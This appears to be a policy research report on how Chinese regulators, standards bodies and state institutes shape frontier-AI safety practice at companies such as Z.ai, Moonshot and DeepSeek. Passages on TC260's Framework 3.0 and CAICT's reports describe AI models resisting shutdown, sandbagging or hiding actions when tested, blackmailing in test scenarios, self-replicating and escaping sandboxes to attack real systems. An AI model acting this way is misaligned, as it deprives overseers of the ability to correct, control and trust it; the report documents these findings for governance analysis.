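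DeepSeek has tested its models for frontier risks without publishing the results, according to unnamed sources cited by the South China Morning Post in September 2025. Chang and Hsiao describe the report in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. If the report is right, DeepSeek's published safety results have gaps partly because of secrecy, not only indifference.

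However, the scope and timing of the evaluation are unknown. Chang and Hsiao say it covered risks to "public safety and social stability", which could mean anything from cyberattacks to political unrest. It is also unknown whether DeepSeek changed a model or a launch date after seeing the results, or whether anyone outside the company helped with the evaluation. Shanghai AI Lab had published findings on self-replication in DeepSeek's models that summer, but nothing connects them to the internal evaluation.

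Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, offers a reason for the silence. She argues that American companies publish risk assessments partly because it helps them raise money, while a Chinese company that calls its model risky may have trouble with regulators and investors. If she is right, public records will understate how often institutes influence Chinese companies, because a company that stopped a launch after a private warning would not disclose it.

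By 2026 this reticence had weakened, at least on hacking. Z.ai and Moonshot both warned publicly that their models could be dangerous. Hacking may be a special case, because the same ability appeals to customers who want to secure their own software. Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, alongside its warning. Companies have no similar product to sell when they discover that a model deceives people or resists being shut down.

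Concordia AI reported on 15 October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department. Its importance depends mainly on whether it can stop a launch over the objections of the people who built the model, and no published release decision shows it doing so. AIIA's pledge asks for safety teams, but the department appeared almost two years after ByteDance signed, so there is only weak evidence that the pledge led to its creation.

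### Foreign practice, institutes' advice or the companies' own reading

Z.ai's release looks partly like an adaptation of Anthropic's. In spring 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, as Fasano and colleagues recount. Z.ai also had security partners and counted the flaws they found, and it compared GLM-5.3's scores with those of Anthropic's models. The American approach differs from both Chinese ones in what it restricts:

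| | Claude Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company limited | Who could use the model | When people could download the weights | The model's hacking skills |
| Who could use it at launch | Selected defenders | Security partners and paying subscribers | Users of Moonshot's apps and API |
| Weights | Closed | Public after two weeks | Promised within 12 days |
| Stated purpose | Give defenders a head start | Test and harden the model | Avoid advancing the frontier of hacking |

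Fully imitating OpenAI and Anthropic would have hurt Z.ai's business. The two American companies can require registration indefinitely because they never publish the weights of these models, whereas Chinese companies attract developers partly by publishing theirs. American restrictions also create an opening for Chinese models. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after Washington restricted access to two Anthropic models.

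American staged releases reflect both company policy and government orders, so a Chinese company that copied them would not be copying a purely voluntary practice. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from using Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). Later that month, the Trump administration was still debating how the two models should reach the public, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

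This pattern explains less of Moonshot's method. OpenAI and Anthropic keep dangerous capabilities in their models and control who can use them. A developer of open weights loses that control once it publishes them, so it makes sense to remove some of those capabilities beforehand. Moonshot could have reached this conclusion on its own.

The institutes' published findings don't explain either decision well. In February, Shanghai AI Lab estimated that the cyberattack threat was low, which gave Z.ai no reason to wait in August. CAICT's results did give Z.ai a reason to strengthen its safeguards, but GLM-5.3's safeguards were easy to bypass. The companies' own test results best explain why they acted, and foreign practice helps explain how Z.ai released its model.

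Regulators may have mattered more than the institutes. Z.ai was among the companies that discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models with the Commerce Ministry, in closed-door talks that began in June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. Moonshot announced its cuts about a week after China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. It must have started filtering the training data before the proposal, but it could have expected the rules.

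## Content rules, national standards and who sets the agenda

Before a Chinese company opens a chatbot to the public, it has to satisfy the CAC that the service handles political and other sensitive content properly. No known binding rule requires a similar test of whether the model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Those dangers appear instead in non-binding frameworks from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. State institutes take part in TC260's work, and the director of one has chaired the committee's AI safety group since March 2026. But the CAC guides the frameworks and decides what companies must do.

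### What a company must do before launch

In July 2023, the CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect that August. The measures cover companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China. They do not cover companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. In practice, this requirement applies to general-purpose chatbots.

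The company can test the service itself or pay an outside assessor, which China's standards allow, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The company sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with information on its training data, blocked keywords and test questions. The provincial officials review the application and pass it to the national CAC. Companies cannot launch until the CAC accepts this filing (备案). In its January 2026 governance report, CAICT advises companies to complete the assessment and the filing before a generative service goes online.

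After a service launches, the CAC can still inspect it, require the company to explain its training data and algorithms, and suspend the service if the company refuses to correct a violation. CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab have no comparable powers, so a company that receives conflicting advice from an institute and the CAC has a strong reason to follow the CAC.

### What the national standard measures

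TC260 set out the tests in a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over in November 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, which companies may in theory ignore. But officials use it to judge filings, so ignoring it would be a good way to have an application rejected. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
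|---|---|---|
| Violating "core socialist values" | 8 | Subverting state power, harming national unity, promoting terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
| Infringing people's rights | 7 | Harming someone's health, reputation or privacy |
| Unsuitability for specialised services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers in fields such as medicine |

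A company needs three banks of questions. The first has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, all from the first two groups, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample. The third has at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, which prevents a company from passing by blocking every question about politics.

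The company also checks its training data. Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 98% must be acceptable.

The standard assigns at least 1,130 questions in the first bank to particular risks, and 850 of them (75%) cover political content or discrimination. Its 31 risks do not include hacking, biological weapons, deceiving developers or loss of control. A careful company might still include questions such as a request for help with a bomb, since these could fall under terrorism or a catch-all for other illegal content.

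An average pass rate is a poor way to catch rare but catastrophic failures. If 20 of the 1,000 sampled questions asked for help making a pathogen, a model that answered all 20 in full would lose only two percentage points and could still pass comfortably.

TC260 did mention frontier risk in its 2024 technical document. It asked providers to pay attention to the risk that AI might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and that it could be used to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. TC260 set no questions or pass rates for these risks, so companies had nothing specific to do about them.

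### What the filing leaves out

The filing applies to public services, not to the publication of weights. Chinese legal experts, including Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek, wrote in a 2025 *Science* article that the rules focus on service providers and exempt research and the open-sourcing of models, according to a summary by AI Safety in China. If they are right, Z.ai needed a filing to offer GLM-5.3 to the Chinese public as a chatbot but not to put its weights on Hugging Face, although only releasing the weights was irreversible.

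The same authors recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because people could misuse open ones in extreme ways. They also urged Chinese developers to provide better evidence of their safety measures. Two company employees were therefore publicly asking for more than the law required, but did not commit their employers to anything.

Most of the rules and guides that followed deal with familiar harms. In September 2025 TC260 published a guide to AI emergencies, with four levels of severity and procedures for suspending a service, retraining a model and reporting to regulators. It covers illegal content, data leaks and cyberattacks, and counts a model that shares hacking techniques as a content incident. It has no provisions on loss of control, though TC260 had warned about that danger in a framework a week earlier. China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in October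 2025, but the article creates no new duties for developers.

A regulation on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, focuses on emotional dependence and the protection of children. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the CAC and four other agencies softened it after publishing a draft. For example, the draft required a human to take over a conversation when a user appeared suicidal, but the final version has only a looser duty to intervene. Companies had reason to want this change, so the rules they follow may partly reflect their own preferences.

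The CAC came closest to addressing loss of control in May 2026, when it and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. According to AsiaOne, the guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Users are supposed to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These requirements are more specific than a general call for safety, but a developer could comply by adding a stop button without testing whether the model would try to disable it.

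### Frontier risk in TC260's three frameworks

TC260 has released a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The dates below place the three versions beside the institutes' main publications and President Xi's speech:

| Date | Source | Treatment of frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | CAICT's first benchmark | Questions about models seeking power |
| 9 September 2024 | TC260's Framework 1.0 | Loss of control as a future possibility; access to weapons knowledge |
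| July 2025 | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI's framework | Red and yellow lines for severe risks |
| 15 September 2025 | TC260's Framework 2.0 | More on weapons; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| November 2025 | CAICT's safety report | Loss of control ranked medium-to-low priority |
| February 2026 | CAICT's benchmark 2.0 | New category for frontier safety |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | AI should always remain under human control |
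| 14 September 2026 | TC260's Framework 3.0 | Models that resist shutdown, deceive testers or launch attacks |

The first version was meant to promote consensus among governments, companies, research institutes and others, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a translation published by SESEC, a European standards project in China. TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. At the time, AI Safety in China described the framework's treatment of frontier risks as substantial. However, Geopolitechs compares this version to a declaration because it contained principles and general countermeasures but little on how to carry them out.

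Framework 2.0 was more practical. In it, TC260 warned that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. For extreme situations it recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control". Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework also contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. They were less impressed by its remedy, which was only to assess more thoroughly how flaws spread from one model to others built on it.

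TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now treats loss of control as a present concern as well as a future one. It describes models that have rewritten or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and others that deliberately did worse or hid their actions when they recognised a test. It warns that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. The preface says AI may improve itself faster than people can predict or control.

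TC260 also gives hacking its own section, which distinguishes between people who use AI to attack and agents that attack on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task. It acknowledges that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and that the developer cannot then repair every copy. This was the central problem with GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had published 17 days earlier.

Framework 3.0 is still voluntary. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark when supervising AI products. He added that companies could win users' trust by following it.

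### Who wrote the frameworks

The CAC guided all three versions. China's national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, which is also under the CAC, organised the drafting of 2.0. Sheehan and Singer report that the acknowledgements include the most influential technical organisations close to government, leading research laboratories and universities. They name two companies, Alibaba and Huawei.

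Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two main contributors to version 3.0 of the framework, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own centre for data and technology. It also mentions other specialist bodies, research institutes and companies without naming them. CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab may well be among them, but the official announcement names only organisations in the CAC's own field.

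Being credited on a document is also weak evidence of influence over it, especially when companies such as Alibaba are credited too. If TC260's advice on open weights is mild, that could be because of the institutes' views, the companies' commercial interests or the government's support for open models.

### Why the order of events does not prove influence

The table is weak evidence that TC260 took its warnings from the institutes and that Xi then repeated them. CAICT did test models for power-seeking five months before TC260 warned about it in Framework 1.0, and Shanghai AI Lab published its red lines two months before Framework 2.0. But two months leaves little time to revise a document that many organisations had to agree on, and TC260 had already included loss of control in 2024, before the lab's framework existed.

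Xi's speech doesn't make clear who influenced whom either. He spoke of "inherent and secondary" risks, and TC260 had already used a similar division in Framework 2.0, so the wording may have come from the technical experts. Two months after the speech, TC260 called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent loss of control. This closely follows Xi's proposals as Kendra Schaefer and Xiaomeng Lu describe them in DigiChina's forum, so here Xi probably influenced TC260.

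His call for AI to remain under human control was not new. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, had used almost the same words at the UN Security Council in September 2025, according to AI Safety in China. Xi had raised loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026, during a broader discussion of future technologies.

Outside events could also have influenced everyone at once. TC260 describes a model that broke out of a test environment and intruded on real systems to improve its score. This closely resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. That was one of the year's best-known AI accidents, so the committee didn't need an institute to learn about it.

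Chinese officials also worried that American models could be used as weapons. On 13 September, the day before TC260 released Framework 3.0, state security minister Chen Yixin warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Lu offers another explanation, that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and took it more seriously as the models approached the frontier.

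Distinctive ideas are better evidence than dates, because two groups are unlikely to invent the same unusual scheme independently. On how to grade risks, TC260 and the institutes have different schemes:

- TC260 considers how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.
- Shanghai AI Lab considers the setting, the source of the threat and the abilities that would make the harm possible.
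- CAICT considers how severe a harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is.

TC260 introduced its three factors in version 2.0 and kept them in version 3.0, by which time the head of Shanghai AI Lab was leading the committee's safety group. This suggests that the lab did not impose its own method on the committee, although its staff could have influenced other parts of the document.

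### The working group led by Shanghai AI Lab's director

TC260 announced a dedicated AI safety group, WG9, on 20 March 2026. Until then, a group on emerging technologies had handled AI together with subjects such as quantum computing. The chair is Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab. AI Safety in China lists four vice-chairs:

- Zhang Zhen of CNCERT
- Wei Kai of CAICT
- Sheng Xiaobao of the Ministry of Public Security's Third Research Institute
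- Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center

The two institutes that have tested the most company models for frontier risks now have a formal place in the body that writes national standards. This is the strongest sign that they can shape the rules. But three of the five leaders come from organisations concerned with cybersecurity or policing, and they may prefer standards on leaks and attacks to ones on loss of control. Concordia AI has also joined the group, so private safety experts are represented.

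At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results. Four days later TC260 published six priorities for the year:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- AI services that imitate human companions
- the safety of agents
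- guardrails that filter a model's inputs and outputs
- data security and personal information

None of the six is specifically about loss of control or biological and chemical weapons. The work on agents comes closest. In a report, TC260 identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. Most of the threats are near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but TC260 also recommended limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. A standard on guardrails could also reduce dangerous misuse, but only on services that keep the guardrails switched on.

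The group was only two weeks old when TC260 published the list, so the priorities probably reflect earlier plans more than Zhou's opinions. A revised plan for the whole system of AI safety standards would be a better test of his influence. The existing plan dates from January 2025 and implements Framework 1.0.

### How an institute's idea could become a requirement

Suppose Shanghai AI Lab wants every developer to test a model's hacking skills before publishing its weights, and to wait if the model crosses a set threshold. At first this is only advice. It could become a requirement in five steps:

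1. The lab publishes the test and threshold, and companies may ignore both.
2. TC260 recommends such testing in its next framework, which is also voluntary.
3. WG9 starts work on a standard and invites institutes and companies to help draft it. Developers can argue for a higher threshold or an easier test.
4. TC260 publishes a recommended national standard.
5. The CAC expects companies to meet the standard in their filings, or a ministry refers to it in a regulation.

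Zhou can do a lot in the third step, but he cannot take the fifth. In this example, the CAC would also need a new rule, because the filing doesn't cover the release of weights.

China can complete such a sequence quickly. Sheehan and Singer recount that TC260 published its draft plan for standards four months after Framework 1.0, and that standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. They expect China to turn its frameworks into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does. But labelling was an easy case because it served the CAC's established interest in controlling information. TC260 invited organisations to draft a standard on grading risks ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, but it was still listing the subject as a priority more than six months later.

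CAICT may also gain influence through ethics reviews. In April 2026 MIIT and nine other institutions finalised measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to have AI projects reviewed before they proceed. An organisation can use its own ethics committee or pay an outside service centre, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT plans to help write the supporting standards and has said it will explore setting up a service centre. It could then review a company's project before work began, which its present tests of finished models cannot do, though the company could still choose another centre.

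If an institute succeeds in this way, its influence will be hard to see in companies' behaviour, because they will be obeying the CAC. Deference to the institute itself would be visible only in the early steps.

### The institutes do not share one agenda

The institutes can rank the same danger very differently. In its November 2025 report, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it judged that the risk, though extremely severe, was unlikely in the near term and depended on immature technology. It ranked data leaks from chatbots in certain industries higher, as a medium priority, because it considered them much more likely, though less severe. It still recommended monitoring loss of control over the long term and preparing technically for it. The report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, which AI Safety in China found surprising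 because CAICT's president had publicly stressed them a few months earlier.

CAICT's January 2026 report covered evidence for loss of control. It described an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged or bypassed its own shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, despite an instruction to allow it, and a test scenario in which an Anthropic model resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. Yet CAICT presented the AIIA benchmark mainly as a way to help companies stay within compliance limits, and wrote that global attention was shifting from large-scale risks to risks that affect industry. A company could follow CAICT's advice and still do little about loss of control.

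Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI has argued for much stronger measures. The framework he helped write for the World Internet Conference in November 2025 warns of threats to human survival and proposes international procedures for stopping dangerous experiments and deployments. The CAC organises that conference, so its officials presumably had the chance to hear the argument. But AI Safety in China notes that the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. Geopolitechs had concluded two months earlier that much of the academic debate on AI governance had little effect on policy.

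Triolo interprets the differences more favourably. In the reports by Graylin and colleagues, he describes a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the technology for testing models while Beijing works out which risks to test and why. He also thinks overlapping institutions are normal in Chinese technology policy. This may be true of the system as a whole, but it does little to help a company decide whether to release a model. If Shanghai AI Lab placed the model in a yellow zone for self-replication and CAICT considered the subject a lower priority, nobody below a regulator could settle the disagreement.

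The institutes' lack of legal authority makes the problem worse. None is known to have the power to demand an unreleased model, so each depends on a developer's goodwill or a regulator's help. Chinese legal scholars have proposed ways to fill the gap. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed giving the State Council, China's cabinet, explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of AI that threatens human survival. Two scholars at Tongji University consider the existing arrangements inadequate and have proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks of open models.

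Neither proposal has become law. Three groups of scholars have drafted versions of a general AI law, but two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against passing one yet. In August a senior foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. Officials' attitudes were changing by then. In September Concordia AI's newsletter ran the headline "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks", four days before TC260 released Framework 3.0.

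### State channels that bypass the institutes

The government can also deal with developers directly. The 2026 meetings about restricting foreign access to China's best models reportedly covered unreleased models, which the institutes have no known power to demand. The reports do not show that officials tested these models or asked for copies.

Graylin offers three possible explanations for why lab leaders nevertheless reported no pressure to close their weights: the leaders did not yet know about the plans, officials disagreed among themselves, or the restrictions would be narrower than a general move to closed models. Rebecca Arcesati writes in DigiChina's forum that the motive for discussing restrictions could be concern about the models' behaviour or fear of losing valuable technology to foreigners. Only the first would have much to do with the institutes' work on frontier risk.

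China's draft export controls, published on 16 October 2026, support the narrower reading. They would apply to 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreign customers' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The Commerce Ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims.

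If the final rules apply to new open-weight models, the ministry could have a say in the decision that the CAC's filing leaves to companies. It might then ask CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab to judge how dangerous a model is, though the reported terms of the draft don't give either one this role.

State ownership would be an even more direct channel. Graylin reports that DeepSeek is partly state-owned and that its valuation rests on the expectation of state support. He does not identify the shareholder, the size of the stake or the date of the investment, and his claim needs confirmation from company records or an announcement. He also reports that central and local governments are seeking shares in AI start-ups, but that companies with plans abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt them there.

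Even a confirmed stake would not show that the state controls DeepSeek's releases. A small holding might bring no say in them, while a board seat or a veto could let an official delay a model without a published order. The shareholder's identity would also matter, since a local investment fund might be most concerned with jobs and growth, and a body linked to the CAC with content.

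## What interviews, surveys and outside assessments report

People who have interviewed, surveyed or assessed China's AI companies mostly say the companies follow regulators. None describes a company changing a decision on a state institute's advice. Z.ai gave the most direct testimony, saying in a 2026 survey that it had not commissioned any independent organisation to test its best model for dangerous abilities before release.

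### The AI Safety Index

That survey was part of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The index grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Seven reviewers gave letter grades, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged them on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F nothing. Anthropic, which came first, is included for comparison:

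| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| **Overall** | **D- (0.88)** | **D- (0.87)** | **F (0.47)** | **C+ (2.66)** |

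The gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to mean anything. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, so low grades were not limited to Chinese companies.

The three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment mainly because they had published so little. The reviewers' evidence sheets list no dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. For Z.ai's GLM-5, they list only a score for finding software flaws, which Z.ai had not presented as a risk assessment. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. If DeepSeek ran frontier-risk tests in private, as the South China Morning Post reported, the company would have received no credit for them.

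The index also leaves out Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax and StepFun. Its reviewers judged Chinese companies without the two clearest cases of restraint, because its evidence ends two months before Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 and four months before Moonshot weakened Kimi's hacking abilities.

### Passive deference to regulation

The index advises all three Chinese companies to move beyond "passive deference to regulation" and do their own safety research. It adds that leaving everything to government guidance would be "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

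This criticism is different from saying that the companies defer to state institutes, and it suggests that they don't. Suppose Shanghai AI Lab privately told Alibaba that an unreleased model had copied itself to avoid being shut down. A company that deferred to the lab would wait, while one that deferred only to regulation would find no rule covering self-copying and launch the model. If the reviewers are right about the three companies, an institute's warning would have little effect on them until a regulator took it up.

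The distinction is less clear when companies follow guidance that is not yet binding. According to the index, Chinese companies often adopt voluntary standards and may adjust to drafts early to keep regulators' goodwill. One draft standard in Shanghai lists malware, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangerous abilities of large models, though the tests it would require cover only cyberattacks. A developer that ran those tests early might be persuaded by the experts behind the draft or expect the draft to become a rule.

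There are also reasons to doubt how well the charge fits each company. The index words it the same way for all three, although their records differ. It counts four papers by Alibaba since 2024 on safety research relevant to extreme risks, and none by Z.ai or DeepSeek. It also credits Z.ai with building some proactive safety research into its products. The index does not make the same charge against Mistral, which also has no published safety framework. The reviewers may have been judging the Chinese system as much as the individual companies.

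These companies also take an active part in rule-making. DeepSeek helped draft the national standard for generative AI services, and Alibaba helped draft the one on labelling AI-generated content, so the standards they comply with partly reflect their own advice.

### Who did the grading

Zeng Yi, one of the seven reviewers, heads the state-backed Beijing-AISI. His institute has tested models from all three Chinese companies, so he probably knew their weaknesses better than most of the panel. He also has an interest in the result, because institutes like his would gain influence if companies looked beyond regulators for advice.

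The institute keeps individual grades confidential, and not every reviewer graded every area. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Zeng graded Chinese companies more harshly or leniently than the others did, or whether he wrote the remark about passivity. His place on the panel shows that the head of one Chinese institute was willing to publicly help grade Chinese companies. But the index is not a Chinese state assessment, since the other six reviewers work at universities and a non-profit in North America and Britain.

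The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. A company that tests carefully could therefore get a lower grade because it disagrees with that call.

### What Z.ai said in the survey

The institute emailed its survey to the nine companies on 20 April 2026. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not, but neither did xAI or Mistral. A Chinese company might also ignore an American campaign group for reasons unrelated to its safety work.

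Z.ai answered no when asked whether it had commissioned organisations with no financial or governance ties to the company to test its most capable public model for dangerous abilities before release. It therefore skipped the follow-up questions about the testers' ties to the company, how much access they had and whether they could publish their findings.

Z.ai's answer is fairly good evidence that it had not invited a state institute to test the model before launch. Outside testing would have helped its grade, so if CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab had tested the model at its request, it had a reason to say so and an easy chance to do it.

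But the question was narrow enough that Z.ai could truthfully say no if an institute had tested the model on its own initiative, if a regulator had ordered the test, or if the tester had ties to the company. It is also unclear which model the answer covers. The survey form listed GLM-4.6 as Z.ai's frontier model, the reviewers assessed GLM-5, and the model Z.ai delayed in August was GLM-5.3.

Western companies reported cooperating with state institutes on the same form. OpenAI said the American and British government institutes had tested early versions of GPT-5.5, and that neither institute had financial or governance ties to the company. Anthropic said the British institute had tested its model's hacking abilities.

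A similar answer from Z.ai would still have left doubt, because the survey covers only a tester's ties to the company, and CAICT's more important tie is to its parent ministry.

Z.ai's other answers suggest that it does more about safety than it publishes:

| Subject | Z.ai's answer |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | None published yet |
| A model that exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk | A written policy requires prompt notice to a regulator or supervisory authority |
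| Emergencies | It can return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, has held a live drill, and has 24-hour contacts at government agencies |
| Training a model to be good at dangerous tasks, to see how harmful it could become | Done for deception and autonomy |
| Rules for using new models inside the company | Formal, but less strict than for public release |
| Plan for keeping human-level AI under control | Exists internally; unpublished because the field is changing fast and solutions are uncertain |
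| Safety research staff | At least ten technical staff, working on immediate product safety |

Z.ai's answer about notifying authorities is the most directly relevant to deference. Its policy is to tell a regulator if it finds that a model is too dangerous. The survey didn't list telling a testing institute as an option, but Z.ai could have added it under "other".

In its answer about deception and autonomy, Z.ai says it trained a model specifically to test this danger, yet the index's evidence sheet for GLM-5 lists no published tests of scheming or misalignment. The company may therefore have studied a form of loss of control without a regulator's order and without telling the public. This weakens the charge of passivity, but the Future of Life Institute could not verify the companies' answers, and Z.ai gave no results.

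### Two observers at the same conference

Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo both attended the World AI Conference in July 2026 and formed different impressions. In the field reports by Graylin and colleagues, Graylin focuses mainly on what the companies want. He found that they treat safety as a compliance obligation and consider the existing rules burdensome. Triolo focuses mainly on the institutes, which he sees as a maturing network whose members have different specialities.

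Both can be right, because the institutes could become much better at testing models while the companies kept ignoring the results. Triolo was impressed by a presentation from Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, on testing a model throughout its development for abilities, safety, behaviour as an agent and use of tools. The presentation is evidence of the lab's skill, but it does not show that Alibaba or DeepSeek would delay a model because of the lab's findings.

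Triolo also argues that such testing requires access to a model's training infrastructure, its internal data and the versions saved during training, and that asking questions through a public interface is not enough. Published weights let an institute study a model's internal workings, but not how it changed during training. The institutes' known tests of company models do not meet this demanding standard, even if their staff are capable.

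Graylin adds a possible reason for the companies' lack of interest in loss of control. He reports that Chinese laboratories think of human-level AI as a system "smart enough to do human work", and as one long-term goal among several. People who expect to build such a system may worry less about losing control of it than people who expect to build something far more intelligent than themselves.

Graylin and Triolo disagree about where official thinking on safety is heading. Graylin found regulators still focused on content and thought that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far. He expected more interest in stopping people from misusing AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Triolo called President Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and thought officials were beginning to define safety more broadly.

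Later events partly support both Triolo and Graylin. In September TC260 warned about models that resist shutdown, which fits Triolo's view of officials. But Z.ai and Moonshot restricted their models because of hacking, the kind of misuse that Graylin had thought more likely to get attention. Neither company announced a similar restriction over loss of control.

Graylin had the better access for judging whether companies defer, because he spoke to laboratory leaders. But he doesn't name them or say how many there were, so "the labs" could mean two companies or all nine. The leaders also had their own interests, such as getting American restrictions on computing power lifted.

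Triolo names the institutions he describes, so others can check much of what he says. However, institutes show their best work at a conference, and he spoke on a panel there about international cooperation. Triolo and Graylin both favour more engagement between the United States and China, which gives them a reason to look for credible Chinese partners. Graylin's unflattering account of the companies runs against that interest, which makes it somewhat more believable.

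### Pressure short of an order

A company that wants political support may have more to gain from a mayor than from an institute. Graylin reports that local governments offer AI companies office space, some computing power and access to city and provincial leaders, and that companies often describe this access as the most valuable help. These leaders' superiors judge them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability, so a leader would get little credit for persuading a company to hold back a dangerous model unless an accident seemed likely to cause unrest.

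Local governments can also apply pressure without issuing an order. According to the index's summary of Chinese regulation, companies that ignore policy guidance can lose subsidies, places in pilot projects and government contracts. Beijing-AISI serves the city where Z.ai develops its models, so Z.ai could feel some of this pressure to follow the institute's advice.

National officials also have reasons to regulate with restraint. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance who contributed to the reports by Graylin and colleagues, writes that the State Council told regulators to ban specific harms quickly and narrowly without discouraging good-faith innovation. She expects officials to treat open-weight models the same way, banning clear misuse while they explore risk tiers and pre-release testing.

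### A private evaluator for comparison

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform could help show whether companies respond differently to a private Chinese evaluator than to state institutes. It covers 15 Chinese and foreign developers and tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. For each risk, it calculates an index based on what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025.

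Over the previous year, the highest risk index had risen by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. But the index for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose early and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier on biology.

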